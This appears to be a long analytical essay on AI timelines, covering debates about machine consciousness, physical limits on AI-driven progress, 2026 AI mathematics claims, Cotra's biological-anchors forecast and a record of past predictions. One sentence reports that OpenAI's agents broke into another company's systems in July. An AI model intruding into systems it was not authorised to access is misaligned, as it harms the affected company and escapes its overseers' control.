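The philosopher Regina Rini argues that people who find machine minds absurd should either believe in an immaterial soul or admit that matter can give rise to mind, and that it will happen faster the second time because people will be doing it on purpose. A writer in The Point, who quotes her in a 2023 essay, rejects this choice, arguing that minds have material preconditions but that not everything material can be designed. On the writer's account, thinking means freely recognising what is true, and a machine that avoids contradictions only because its mechanism prevents them isn't doing that. But the writer concedes that many people will ask why this matters if engineers can arrange for intelligence to emerge, which is roughly what training does.

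David Bentley Hart accepts Rini's choice and sides with spirit. His book *All Things Are Full of Gods* (2024) is a dialogue between four Greek gods. Psyche presents Hart's view of mind, while Hephaistos, the god of technology, defends mechanical materialism, which holds that everything consists of purposeless matter obeying physical laws. In *The Irreducible*, a conversation between the same gods published in The Lamp, Psyche hesitates before picking a rose. She reflects that her choice involved purpose, judgement and a single point of view, and concludes that none of these can come from matter as mechanists describe it. She believes that mind is more fundamental than matter and has its source in God.

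Psyche argues that science deliberately describes things from the outside, in the third person, whereas experience exists only from the inside, so more measurements of the brain will never close the gap between the two. Hephaistos answers that it is dangerous to predict what science can't discover, and wonders whether many tiny mechanisms create the illusion of an inner self. Psyche replies that only a conscious mind can have an illusion.

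This is a strong statement of the hard problem, and Hephaistos responds only with a promise that science will solve it. But Psyche also says that no machine will ever have "functions even remotely analogous to the operations of the mind", which doesn't follow. People can observe functions from the outside. The gap she describes is between functions and experience, so a machine might have all the functions without the experience.

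Charles Carman's *One to Zero* (The New Atlantis, 2025) explains another of Hart's arguments, this one about language models. A repetitive sequence of letters compresses easily into a short rule but conveys little. The text of *Anna Karenina*, Hart says, is "utterly random" as a sequence of letters, yet its meaning becomes more definite with every page. He concludes that a system built to find patterns can only imitate meaning, and that people supply the meaning, as they do for the beads of an abacus.

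The claim that text is random is wrong. DeepMind's Chinchilla typically gave the right token in a text a probability of about one in seven, though it had tens of thousands to choose from. If the text were random, Chinchilla couldn't have done better than one in tens of thousands. Carman accepts that text may have local patterns but says the whole has none. No model could have predicted *Anna Karenina* word for word before Tolstoy wrote it, but neither could the people who knew him. Hart may still be right that meaning isn't a quantity and that language models grasp none of it. In that case, a model could draft a sound contract without understanding contracts.

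The machines' supposed lack of a mind doesn't reassure Hart. According to Carman, he fears that the people building this technology might succeed, and that a world they remade around prediction and control would have little room for meaning.

### Dawkins's conversation with Claude

Douthat, a Catholic, returned to the subject in a May 2026 column for the New York Times. He discussed an essay by the biologist Richard Dawkins, a prominent atheist, about conversations with Claude, which Dawkins called "Claudia". Dawkins was deeply impressed, and he raised a problem for materialists like himself, who believe that consciousness evolved because it was useful. He asked what consciousness is for if Claude can do so much without it.

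Douthat sees "no obvious escape from mystery". If Claude is conscious, people have made a conscious mind without knowing how consciousness works. He compares this to *Field of Dreams*, in which Kevin Costner builds a baseball field and ghosts come to play. If Claude isn't conscious, then evolution could apparently have produced capable creatures with no inner life, and it is hard to see why we have one. He expects AI to leave many people less sure of both atheism and religion.

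The first possibility is strange, but it isn't unusual for people to make something they don't understand, as Appert did with canned food. One possible answer to the second is that consciousness is how brains manage certain tasks, even if computers can manage them differently. A pocket calculator multiplies without writing anything down, but pencil and paper are still useful to a schoolchild. Neither answer solves the hard problem. The important point for the forecasts is that Douthat's puzzle arises only because Claude is so capable.

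### What survives if physicalism is false

The forecasters' main milestones don't require physicalism. An AI system could replace a company's researchers, or help build a better successor, whether or not it had experiences. Physicalism would matter if an immaterial mind contributed something to human work that no machine could imitate. Chalmers associates this kind of view with Descartes and regards it as perhaps the most important remaining objection to human-level AI. Someone who holds it should expect AI to remain unable to do some kinds of work, and needs to explain which ones and why.

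Forecasts that start from the brain depend more on assumptions about the mind. One of Chalmers's arguments for human-level AI assumes that the brain is a machine and that engineers will eventually be able to emulate it. An older method uses the brain's computing power to estimate how much computation AGI needs, so it would miss any part of human thinking that happens outside the physical brain. Forecasts based on trends in AI performance don't use a figure for the brain.

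Accepting a theory of consciousness doesn't imply that superintelligence is near, either. In 2010, Chalmers believed that the right computational structure would be enough for a mind, but he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades because he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

Mind uploading, the idea of scanning a person's brain and running it as a program, does depend on such a theory. Chalmers rejects physicalism and still thinks an upload could be conscious, so rejecting physicalism isn't enough to rule uploading out. But if Seth or Hart is right, the program might talk exactly like the dead person without being conscious. Seth adds that people who think an upload must copy the brain in exquisite detail undermine their own case by conceding that the biology may matter. Douthat mentioned to Kokotajlo a 2017 blog post in which Sam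 Altman imagined people merging with machines. Kokotajlo said that this hope isn't very common among AI researchers, and his own forecasts don't rely on it.

Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. A machine's success at tasks can't confirm these predictions, because sceptics also expect machines that seem conscious. Schwitzgebel thinks such machines may arrive before anyone can tell which side is right.

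## What intelligence can and cannot do in the physical world

An AI system that could do all of a chemist's thinking, with or without a mind, would still need a laboratory. Cures for diseases, an economy run by robots and new kinds of weapon all require work in the physical world. Critics say forecasters are too quick to assume that machines that think better than people could bring these things about.

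In his open letter, Steven Pinker denies that intelligence is a quantity and also objects that any intelligent system is "inherently limited by knowledge about the world attainable only by observation and experimentation". For example, chemists in the 1950s knew the exact structure of the sedative thalidomide but could not tell from it that the drug would damage unborn children.

Scott Alexander's argument that each model will be more intelligent than the last doesn't remove this limit, since a more intelligent chemist also has to wait for results. One of the successes Alexander cites against Pinker is an OpenAI model's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical result that needed no laboratory. According to IT之家, Pinker still takes the risks of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously.

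### Fast and slow feedback

In his October 2026 Korea Times column *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, argues that AI has transformed coding, mathematics and weather forecasting because these fields offer plenty of data, quick feedback and clear right and wrong answers, so small errors don't build up. He says cancer research is different because it needs experiments on living things, which can take years.

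Weather is as physical as cancer, so Mukunda's distinction is really between fast and slow feedback, not between thought and matter. A forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, while a researcher testing whether a drug prevents cancer may have to wait a decade.

Clever people can sometimes get feedback sooner. In 1903 Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his aeroplane fell into the Potomac River because the design of his small models didn't work at full size. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Mukunda uses the story to show that feedback can matter more than resources. But it also shows that inventors can devise faster tests, and a superintelligence might be very good at devising them.

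### The Manhattan Project

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Mukunda replies that the United States already tried something similar at Los Alamos, the laboratory where Robert Oppenheimer, Richard Feynman and other leading physicists designed the atomic bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that Los Alamos accounted for 4% (about $80 million) of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion. The plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have been built without scientists, but that scientists alone could not have built it.

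These figures show that even brilliant physicists needed an enormous industry, but the cost of the physicists' work doesn't measure how much it contributed. Frisch and Peierls's calculation cost almost nothing, and without it governments would have had little reason to build plants to separate uranium.

The plants also required a lot of money but relatively little time. Workers started building the first large plutonium reactor, at Hanford in Washington state, in 1943, and it was running by September 1944. The example is therefore evidence against a superintelligence transforming the world in a week from inside a data centre, but it is consistent with a rich government taking only a few years to build what a superintelligence designs.

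Mukunda also argues that discoveries get harder to make as a field advances. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found that doubling the density of computer chips takes over 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But chip density kept doubling over those decades because companies kept hiring. If AI could supply millions of extra researchers, progress might continue, at least until something other than researchers ran short.

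### Wartime factories

Douthat put a version of this objection to Daniel Kokotajlo, suggesting that his scenarios assume a sufficiently capable intelligence could do almost anything. An AI that sells Coca-Cola slightly better than an advertising agency, he said, doesn't thereby control a democracy. Kokotajlo agreed, and said that forecasters have to ask separately how much real-world power each ability would bring.

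He and his co-authors based their estimate for robot factories on the Second World War, when the United States turned car factories into bomber factories over a couple of years. He thought a superintelligence might turn car factories into robot factories in perhaps six months, because it would plan better than the best people.

That estimate can be checked with Amdahl's law, a formula from computing that Anthropic researchers have also applied to AI, according to Mukunda. If better thinking speeds up only part of a project, then:

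overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the time spent thinking, planning and correcting mistakes, and s is how many times faster AI makes that part. For a fourfold speed-up, such as cutting 24 months to six, p would have to be at least 75%, even if AI reduced the thinking to no time at all. At least 18 of the 24 months must therefore have gone on delays that better thinking would remove.

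Ford's experience mass-producing bombers makes that look optimistic. Ford began building its Willow Run factory in Michigan in 1941 to produce a bomber that had first flown in 1939, but the factory didn't reach its target of one bomber an hour until 1944. A superintelligence might have avoided some of the redesigns that delayed Ford, but Ford also struggled to find and house workers. Producing Kokotajlo's robots would be harder in another way, because nobody yet has a proven design for a robot plumber.

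Douthat expected five to ten years to pass between the first good design for such a robot and large numbers of factories making it, because people would still control the land and the supply chains. Kokotajlo called this reasonable but expected the work to go substantially faster. He imagined governments creating special economic zones with no red tape, for fear of falling behind China. His estimate therefore depends on what governments choose to do as well as on how good the machines are at engineering.

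### Learning more from each experiment

Kokotajlo said that superintelligent systems could run simulations and "might just learn more from each real-world experiment". Mukunda partly agrees, saying that intelligence might improve a researcher's hit rate.

A hypothetical drug search shows how much time better-designed experiments could save. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds stops a disease. Each test takes a year and gives only a yes or a no, but researchers can mix compounds without affecting the result. Testing the compounds one at a time could take 999 years. Researchers could instead test a mixture of 500, keep whichever half contains the right compound, and repeat. They would finish in at most ten years, because ten yes-or-no tests can distinguish among up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 compounds.

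A third researcher could finish in one year by giving each compound a different ten-digit binary number and testing ten mixtures at once. The first mixture contains every compound whose number starts with 1, the second every compound with 1 as its second digit, and so on. The ten results give the number of the right compound. But a researcher who knew nothing about the compounds, however intelligent, could not be sure of finding the right one with fewer than ten tests or in less than a year. In real medicine the gain would usually be much smaller, because nobody can give a patient 500 drugs at once.

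Existing data can sometimes take the place of new experiments. AlphaFold can predict in minutes a protein structure that might once have taken a laboratory months or years to determine. But it learned to do this from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades. Few other parts of biology have such a large and well-organized set of experimental results.

Amodei predicts that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. This speed-up of about ten times is far smaller than a computer's speed advantage over a person at arithmetic. He allows for physical limits, and in the same essay asks what becomes scarce when intelligence is plentiful. He gives the example of particle physicists, who have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Mukunda is sceptical even of the tenfold estimate. Nobody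 has yet automated biological research on anything like this scale, so there is little evidence about how large the speed-up would be.

### Mathematics without a laboratory

Mathematicians don't need to wait for cells to grow, and AI advanced very quickly in mathematics in 2026. The table lists the best-known claims and how far anyone has checked them, according to the Hindustan Times articles *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* and *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

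| Claim | Announced by | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes: a fluid under a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed | OpenAI, 8 September | The proof passes Lean. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, says the problem has "apparently been settled" but is still reviewing it |
| Navier–Stokes: the same can happen with no outside force | Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, 20 November | Nobody else can fully check it until they release a file of numerical data |
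| The Riemann hypothesis is true | Alpöge, working with Claude, 20 November | Two organisations that specialise in Lean certified the statement and the proof, but there is no readable explanation |
| Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, is mathematically sound | OpenAI, 26 October | Five physicists whom OpenAI convened accepted it on 10 November, but OpenAI had not published the written proof |
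| The Kakeya conjecture, about rotating a needle in a small space, holds in any number of dimensions | OpenAI, 26 October | OpenAI released the proof for experts to study |

OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in early October, many with Lean proofs, and warned that those without them could contain errors. In *AI #189*, the blogger Zvi counts solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems among them and puts the average computing time at three hours per question on a high-end model.

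OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows why progress can be so fast. The equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could speed up without limit in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already found a promising method. They combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one whose speed becomes infinite. But the prize rules require the outside force driving the flow to be smooth, and theirs was not. OpenAI's agents appear to have overcome that last obstacle.

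According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof some 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model took 17 hours to formalize it in Lean. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would do about as much work as one agent running continuously for a century. Adding agents lets a developer search more ideas at once, but it can't make a dish of cells grow faster.

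Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* points out that an AI model can try thousands of flawed mathematical arguments because the proof checker Lean will reject them, but that medicine and materials science have no equivalent.

People still have to confirm that the code states the right problem. That article reports that nobody outside the team had done so for the Riemann proof, but it seems to overlook the two organisations' joint statement of 21 November. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct. For Navier–Stokes, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code doesn't match its written proof. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, so the mismatch is probably not fatal.

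Even a correct proof about the equations of physics may not help people control nature. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous, whereas real water consists of molecules and can't move infinitely fast. According to Quanta Magazine, the Navier–Stokes result therefore has no immediate practical consequences. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, doubts that OpenAI's proof will change how physicists work, because they already trusted the theory's predictions.

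### Evidence from biology

In the best experiment on whether AI helps people in a laboratory, conducted in the summer of 2025, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI and the internet or the internet alone. The novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus from genetic material. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

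Those percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, though this difference could also be due to chance.

The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date. It tested whether AI could make up for a beginner's lack of practical skill, so it provides little evidence about what an experienced biologist could do with a 2026 model, and even less about what a superintelligence could do with its own robotic laboratory. But it shows that a model's knowledge of biology doesn't automatically lead to success in the lab.

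In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude may have interpreted the evidence well, but people had already spent years collecting it.

Mathematicians also disputed credit for the Navier–Stokes proof. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on his and Alpöge's unpublished work, which OpenAI denied. Whoever deserves the credit, the proof took a few days and a computer can check it. The enzyme dispute matters more to forecasts of physical progress because it concerns whether AI can do without the years of laboratory work.

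### A superhuman biologist would still have to wait

The contrast between mathematics and biology is a reason to expect physical change to lag behind superhuman thinking. The lag could be months or years for a new factory, and longer for a drug against a slow-developing disease. A forecaster who expects superintelligence in 2028 therefore has no good reason to expect a cure for every cancer in 2029.

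Some kinds of power need no new factories or drugs. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, they needed only existing computers. So the slow pace of experiments gives little protection against cyberattacks or anything else an AI can do through software.

Slow experiments don't stop AI from surpassing people at programming or mathematics. AI research itself is mostly software, though it still needs chips and electricity. Mukunda notes that Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought estimate roughly 60% odds that fully automated AI research would fit three years of progress into one, even though their model assumes falling returns as software nears its limits.

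AI could become superhuman at biology while experiments remain slow, because human biologists also have to wait for cells to grow. An AI that chose better experiments and learned more from each result would outperform the best of them, even if its first drug took ten years to reach patients.

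## How ignorance about the mind should affect a forecast

Nobody has a theory that can be used to calculate how far AI is from superintelligence, but it hasn't been shown that developers need such a theory to build it. Together, these points give little reason to be confident that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, or that it won't. But governments deciding whether to regulate AI and students choosing a career have to act on some expectation about when it will arrive, so they need to know which dates are plausible and how likely each one is.

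### Williams and Bengio on uncertainty

The philosopher Dan Williams published *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), a defence of what he calls "responsible AI scepticism", on 22 November 2026, the day Alexandr Wang announced that superintelligence was arriving. Williams breaks the enthusiasts' view into three predictions: within a few years, AI will do most of the work of improving AI; this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person at virtually every cognitive task; and those systems will transform the world very shortly after they arrive.

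Williams points out that each prediction combines a direction with a speed and a scale. He accepts the directions but doubts the speeds and scales. He thinks AI may improve itself more slowly than enthusiasts expect, superintelligence may be less powerful and more uneven, and society may change more gradually. Unlike Hart or Penrose, he doesn't assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could reproduce.

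His scepticism starts from the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The rule is sensible but hard to apply here, because the same forecast can sound extraordinary or ordinary depending on how it is worded. Some forecasters start with the ordinary-sounding claim that a trend that has lasted for several years will last for two more, and in a few steps conclude that the biggest change in human history will begin by 2028. A low starting probability can also rise quickly. If someone gives the forecasters a 1% chance of being right, and then sees evidence that is 20 times more likely if they are right than if they are wrong, the chance becomes about 17%.

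Williams admits that he knows of no conclusive argument for his side. He concludes that sceptics must accept that the enthusiasts might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, once took a stricter view of forecasts. His blog post *Superintelligence* responded to a January 2022 newspaper article that predicted AI would surpass the human brain by 2029. He said there was "no scientific basis for making such predictions", because research can stall on a problem for a long time or leap ahead after a breakthrough. He thought people should be warier of predictions that seemed more precise.

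Bengio was confident that people could eventually build AI smarter than themselves, since brains are complex machines and prove that some level of intelligence is possible. He was much less sure that AI could become wildly more intelligent than people. He still argued that governments should start regulating AI right away, because nobody knew how fast it would advance.

Bengio changed his mind about the timing in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. He had thought that human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and he now estimated that superhuman AI would take 5 to 20 years. He had seen machines do things he hadn't expected so soon, but no new theory of the mind had appeared. His new range, 2028 to 2043, was wide enough to be consistent with much of what he had written before.

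### How much a missing theory lowers the odds

A simple calculation shows how doubt about the need for a theory affects a forecast. The figures in it are illustrations, not estimates. Let p be the probability that superintelligence requires a new theory of the mind. Suppose that the chance of superintelligence by some date is 2% if it does require one, because somebody would have to find the theory and then apply it in time. If it doesn't, suppose the chance is 40%. The overall chance is then:

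chance = 0.02 × p + 0.40 × (1 − p)

| Probability that a theory is necessary (p) | Chance of superintelligence by the date |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 21% |
| 0.9 | 6% |

Someone who has no idea whether AI needs a theory, and so sets p at 0.5, should put the chance of superintelligence at about one in five. The chance falls below 5% only if p is more than 0.92. On these figures, a critic can dismiss the possibility only if they are very sure that AI needs a theory.

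Evidence can change p. Suppose AI keeps improving for another year, and that this is three times as likely if no theory is necessary as if one is. The odds that a theory is necessary fall from 1:1 to 1:3, so p falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the chance of superintelligence by the date rises from 21% to about 30%. A second, equally strong piece of evidence would reduce p to 0.1 and raise the chance to 36%. But a second year of the same trend may add little new evidence, so it would be a mistake to divide the odds by three every year. However much evidence of this kind comes in, the chance can't exceed 40%, because that is what it would be if we knew that no theory was necessary.

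Critics and forecasters would dispute different figures:

- Paul Allen and Mark Greaves would set p close to 1, since they thought nobody could write the software without a deep understanding of cognition. Kokotajlo, who says that AI systems are trained and not built, would set it close to 0.
- Forecasters might object that 2% is too low, because AI could help to find the missing theory. If the figure were 15%, the overall chance at p = 0.9 would be 17.5% instead of 6%.
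- Critics might say that 40% is too high even if AI needs no theory, since developers could run out of money, electricity or suitable training data. At 10%, the overall chance would be only 6% when p is 0.5.
- Critics could also deny that progress is evidence against the need for a theory. If existing methods can produce ever better test scores without ever producing general intelligence, rising scores are about equally likely either way, and p should stay where it was.

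The last dispute depends on what kind of progress people see. A gain of a few more points on a mathematics test might be almost as likely whether or not superintelligence needs a theory of thought. An AI system that reliably chose good research projects would be stronger evidence that no such theory is needed, because critics say training can't produce that sort of ability without a better understanding of thought.

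The calculation also simplifies by treating a theory as either necessary or not. Developers might need to understand only one part of intelligence, such as good judgement about research, and could train the rest by trial and error. They might then need only a few years to gain that understanding.

### Why doubt can bring a date closer

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes the common assumption that a humbler forecast is a later one in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written as a dialogue. One character, Humbali, argues that because Yudkowsky might be wrong to expect AGI fairly soon, he should spread his probability over more years, which would make his median estimate later.

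Yudkowsky replies by asking about a forecast with a median of 50,000 years. It spreads its probability very thinly, so by Humbali's reasoning it should be extremely humble. But if the chance of AGI is the same every year, such a forecast gives this chance of AGI within the next 1,000 years:

1 − 2^(−1,000/50,000) ≈ 1.4%

Anyone who claimed to be nearly 99% sure that AGI was more than 1,000 years away would seem overconfident, not humble.

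Humbali is right that ignorance about the mind should make some people give more weight to later dates, but it should make others give more weight to earlier ones. Suppose Ann's median estimate for superintelligence is two years from now, with an 80% chance that it takes between one and four years. Ben's median is 24 years, with an 80% chance that it takes between 12 and 48. If both forecasts follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, Ann gives only about a 1 in 700 chance to a wait of more than ten years, and Ben gives practically no chance to a wait of less than three.

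Now suppose Ann and Ben both realise they know much less than they thought. They keep their middle estimates but widen their ranges to run from a sixth of the estimate to six times it. Ann now sees a one-in-eight chance of waiting more than ten years, and Ben a 7% chance of waiting less than three. Ignorance about the mind therefore gives someone who expects superintelligence soon a reason to plan for a long delay, and someone who expects it in 2050 a reason to plan for an early arrival.

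### A forecast based on the brain

The forecasters of 2026 mostly extrapolate from the performance of AI systems. But an influential 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, based its dates partly on brain science. It estimated when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Cotra reasoned that the brain proves general intelligence is possible, so the computation that went into producing a brain might indicate how much is needed to train a comparable AI. She then asked when a developer could afford that much computation.

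Cotra started by estimating how fast the brain computes. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another. Each passes on about one signal a second, and each signal is roughly equivalent to one arithmetic operation. That makes about 10¹⁵ operations a second, though the report Cotra relied on gave a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. She assumed that AI would be ten times less efficient than the brain and would need 10¹⁶ operations a second.

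Training a model takes far more computation than running it, and Cotra had no direct way to derive one figure from the other. She used six comparisons, which she called biological anchors. The table gives the middle estimate for each, according to Epoch AI's summary of her report.

| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | It takes about as much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ |
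| Neural network, short horizon | The model is as powerful as a brain and gets useful feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and waits years for feedback | 10³³ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The wait for feedback is between 17 minutes and 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Neural network, long horizon | The wait for feedback is between 12 days and 32 years | 10³⁷ |
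| Evolution | It takes as much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

The horizon matters because training a model requires feedback on whether a change to its behaviour was an improvement. That feedback is almost immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but it might take years for one that runs a company. Epoch AI reports that Cotra regarded the horizon as the largest source of uncertainty in her forecast.

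The evolution anchor shows how rough some of the estimates were. Cotra multiplied about 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution by 10²⁰ animals alive at any time and 10⁵ operations per second for each animal, which gives 10⁴¹ operations. Alexander explains that this treats every animal as a nematode worm, because worms are so numerous that other animals hardly affect the total.

The largest estimate is ten trillion times the smallest. Cotra gave 65% of the weight to the three neural-network anchors together, 10% each to evolution and the genome, and 5% to a human lifetime. She reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all the anchors were too low.

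She then worked out when such training would become affordable. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so 10³³ would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, far more than the world's annual output. But she expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years and better methods to halve the amount required every two to three years. She also expected the most a developer would spend to double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. She concluded that transformative AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. She released the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, where she warned that its numbers were "very much in flux".

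Exponential growth makes a forecast with a ten-trillion-fold range more useful than it sounds. If the computation a developer can effectively use grows 3.6 times a year, it grows tenfold in about 1.8 years. A thousandfold error in estimating the brain's computing power would then move the forecast date by only about five and a half years, or by about three years if growth is 10.7 times a year. So a forecaster can know very little about the brain and still get a fairly narrow range of dates, provided that the brain's computation is a good guide to what AI needs.

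### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky denied that comparing the computing power of brains and computers was any guide to when AGI would arrive. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy in very different ways. He argued that they also use computation in very different ways, and that the comparison seemed reasonable only because people knew less about how brains compute than about how they use energy.

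He said that the date of AGI depends on three things:

1. How much computing power is available.
2. How much people know about building intelligent machines.
3. How much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge.

Forecasters can graph the first, but he thought they knew almost nothing about the other two. His example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the brain's computing power and predicted human-level AI by about 2010. Moravec was nearly right about computers, which reached the required speed in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow.

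Alexander illustrates the objection with an imaginary Victorian scientist who wants to know when ships will travel through space. The scientist notices that the Moon travels through space, so he extrapolates the growth of ocean liners to find the date when they will be as big as the Moon. But no one would have learned to build rockets by building larger ships.

Cotra accounted for growing knowledge by assuming that better methods would steadily reduce the computation required. Yudkowsky answered that the builders of AGI would probably use a different method, not a more efficient version of the one she had in mind. If Cotra's assumption were right, he said, researchers in 2021 should have been able to reproduce any recent achievement using the methods of 2006 and about 50 times as much computing power. He thought this was absurd, because the neural networks of 2006 stopped working when people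 added too many layers.

Evidence from computer chess supports both sides. In a discussion that Alexander quotes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano compared the program that won the world computer championship in 1995 with a modern one. Modern software would have let the winner use about 50 times less computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of that computation by well over 1,000 times. This suggests that hardware mattered more. But Christiano added that the old software couldn't reach the standard of 2015 on any realistic computer, so reaching that standard also required better software.

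Yudkowsky also believed that AGI would come sooner than Cotra predicted, but that is hard to infer from his claim that her method was worthless. A new AI technique might need less computation, or deep learning might fail and leave researchers waiting decades for a better idea. In the dialogue he concedes that there is "some justice" in this complaint, then says that Cotra's method gave almost no information about the date and that he had separate reasons to think her date too late.

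### What the 2020 forecast got wrong

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her forecast for transformative AI earlier, giving it a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had set a lower threshold for what counted as transformative and become more open to the idea that models could learn from short tasks. AI had also improved surprisingly fast.

In February 2026, Alexander revisited the original report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He found that Cotra had been roughly right about how much companies would spend and how fast computation would become cheaper, and right that more computation would keep producing better AI. Her big mistake was underestimating how quickly researchers would find more efficient methods. She had assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Over ten years, methods become 14 times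 as efficient at 30% a year and 59,000 times as efficient at 200%.

Cotra had based her assumption mainly on one study, which found that the computation needed to reach a fixed standard of image recognition fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is an improvement of about 72% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built. Her caution made the forecast worse, but the study's own figure would also have been far too low. Alexander says later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones like image recognition. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of her model than on the other three main parts.

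Alexander reports that effective computation grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the 3.6 projected in the model. By a rough calculation, this difference moves the forecast date forward by about ten years. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10³⁴ is 300 billion times as much. Reaching it would take about 21 years at the projected rate, until 2041, but only about 11 years at the faster rate, until 2031. In 2025 the analyst John Crox did a more careful version of this calculation with an updated model by the researcher Tom Davidson, whose original median was 2043. With the newer growth figures, Crox got 2030.

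This history partly supports Yudkowsky, because the forecast was wrong about human knowledge, which he had said nobody could graph. But the growth of knowledge turned out to be measurable and didn't require the kind of revolution he had expected. The brain estimates were not the main problem, since Alexander found that keeping only the most plausible anchor would hardly have changed the result.

However, AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet say that 2052 was wrong or that 2030 is right. Alexander judges the original forecast partly by the expectations of people in the field in 2026, and those could be wrong too. If AI turns out to need something that more computation can't supply, the corrected model will have been further from the truth than Cotra's.

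Alexander takes the episode as a warning to people who treat every flaw in a forecast as a reason to relax. Critics could rightly have said in 2020 that Cotra's model was full of guesses, but its largest error made superintelligence look further away than her other assumptions implied. Errors can also make a forecast too early, as happened in Moravec's case.

### How past predictions turned out

Both enthusiasts and sceptics have made predictions with dates, and many on each side have failed badly.

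| Year | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| 1988 | Moravec: human-level AI by about 2010 | It did not arrive |
| 1997 | Piet Hut, an astrophysicist: a computer may need a hundred years to beat people at Go | AlphaGo beat a leading professional in 2016 |
| 1999 | Yudkowsky: self-improving AI will far surpass people by 2020 | It did not |
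| 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks: AI will read scans better than radiologists in five or perhaps ten years, so hospitals should stop training them | Hospitals were still training radiologists ten years later |
| 2021 | Forecasters recruited for the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt: AI will score about 13% on a hard mathematics test by June 2022 | The best score was about 50% |
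| 2022 | Superforecasters: a 2.3% chance that AI will reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | It did so in July 2025 |

Enthusiasts' worst predictions have mostly been about general intelligence or machines taking over a whole occupation, while sceptics' worst have mostly been about particular games and tests. Both records could therefore be good guides. AI may continue to master specific tasks sooner than sceptics expect, while machines that can do everything take longer to arrive than enthusiasts expect.

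The AI Futures Project's milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, lies between the two. It covers only one occupation, and much of the work is programming, which computers can check. But Hinton's forecast about radiologists shows that it can be misleading to predict an occupation's fate from one of its tasks. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and decide which scans a patient needs.

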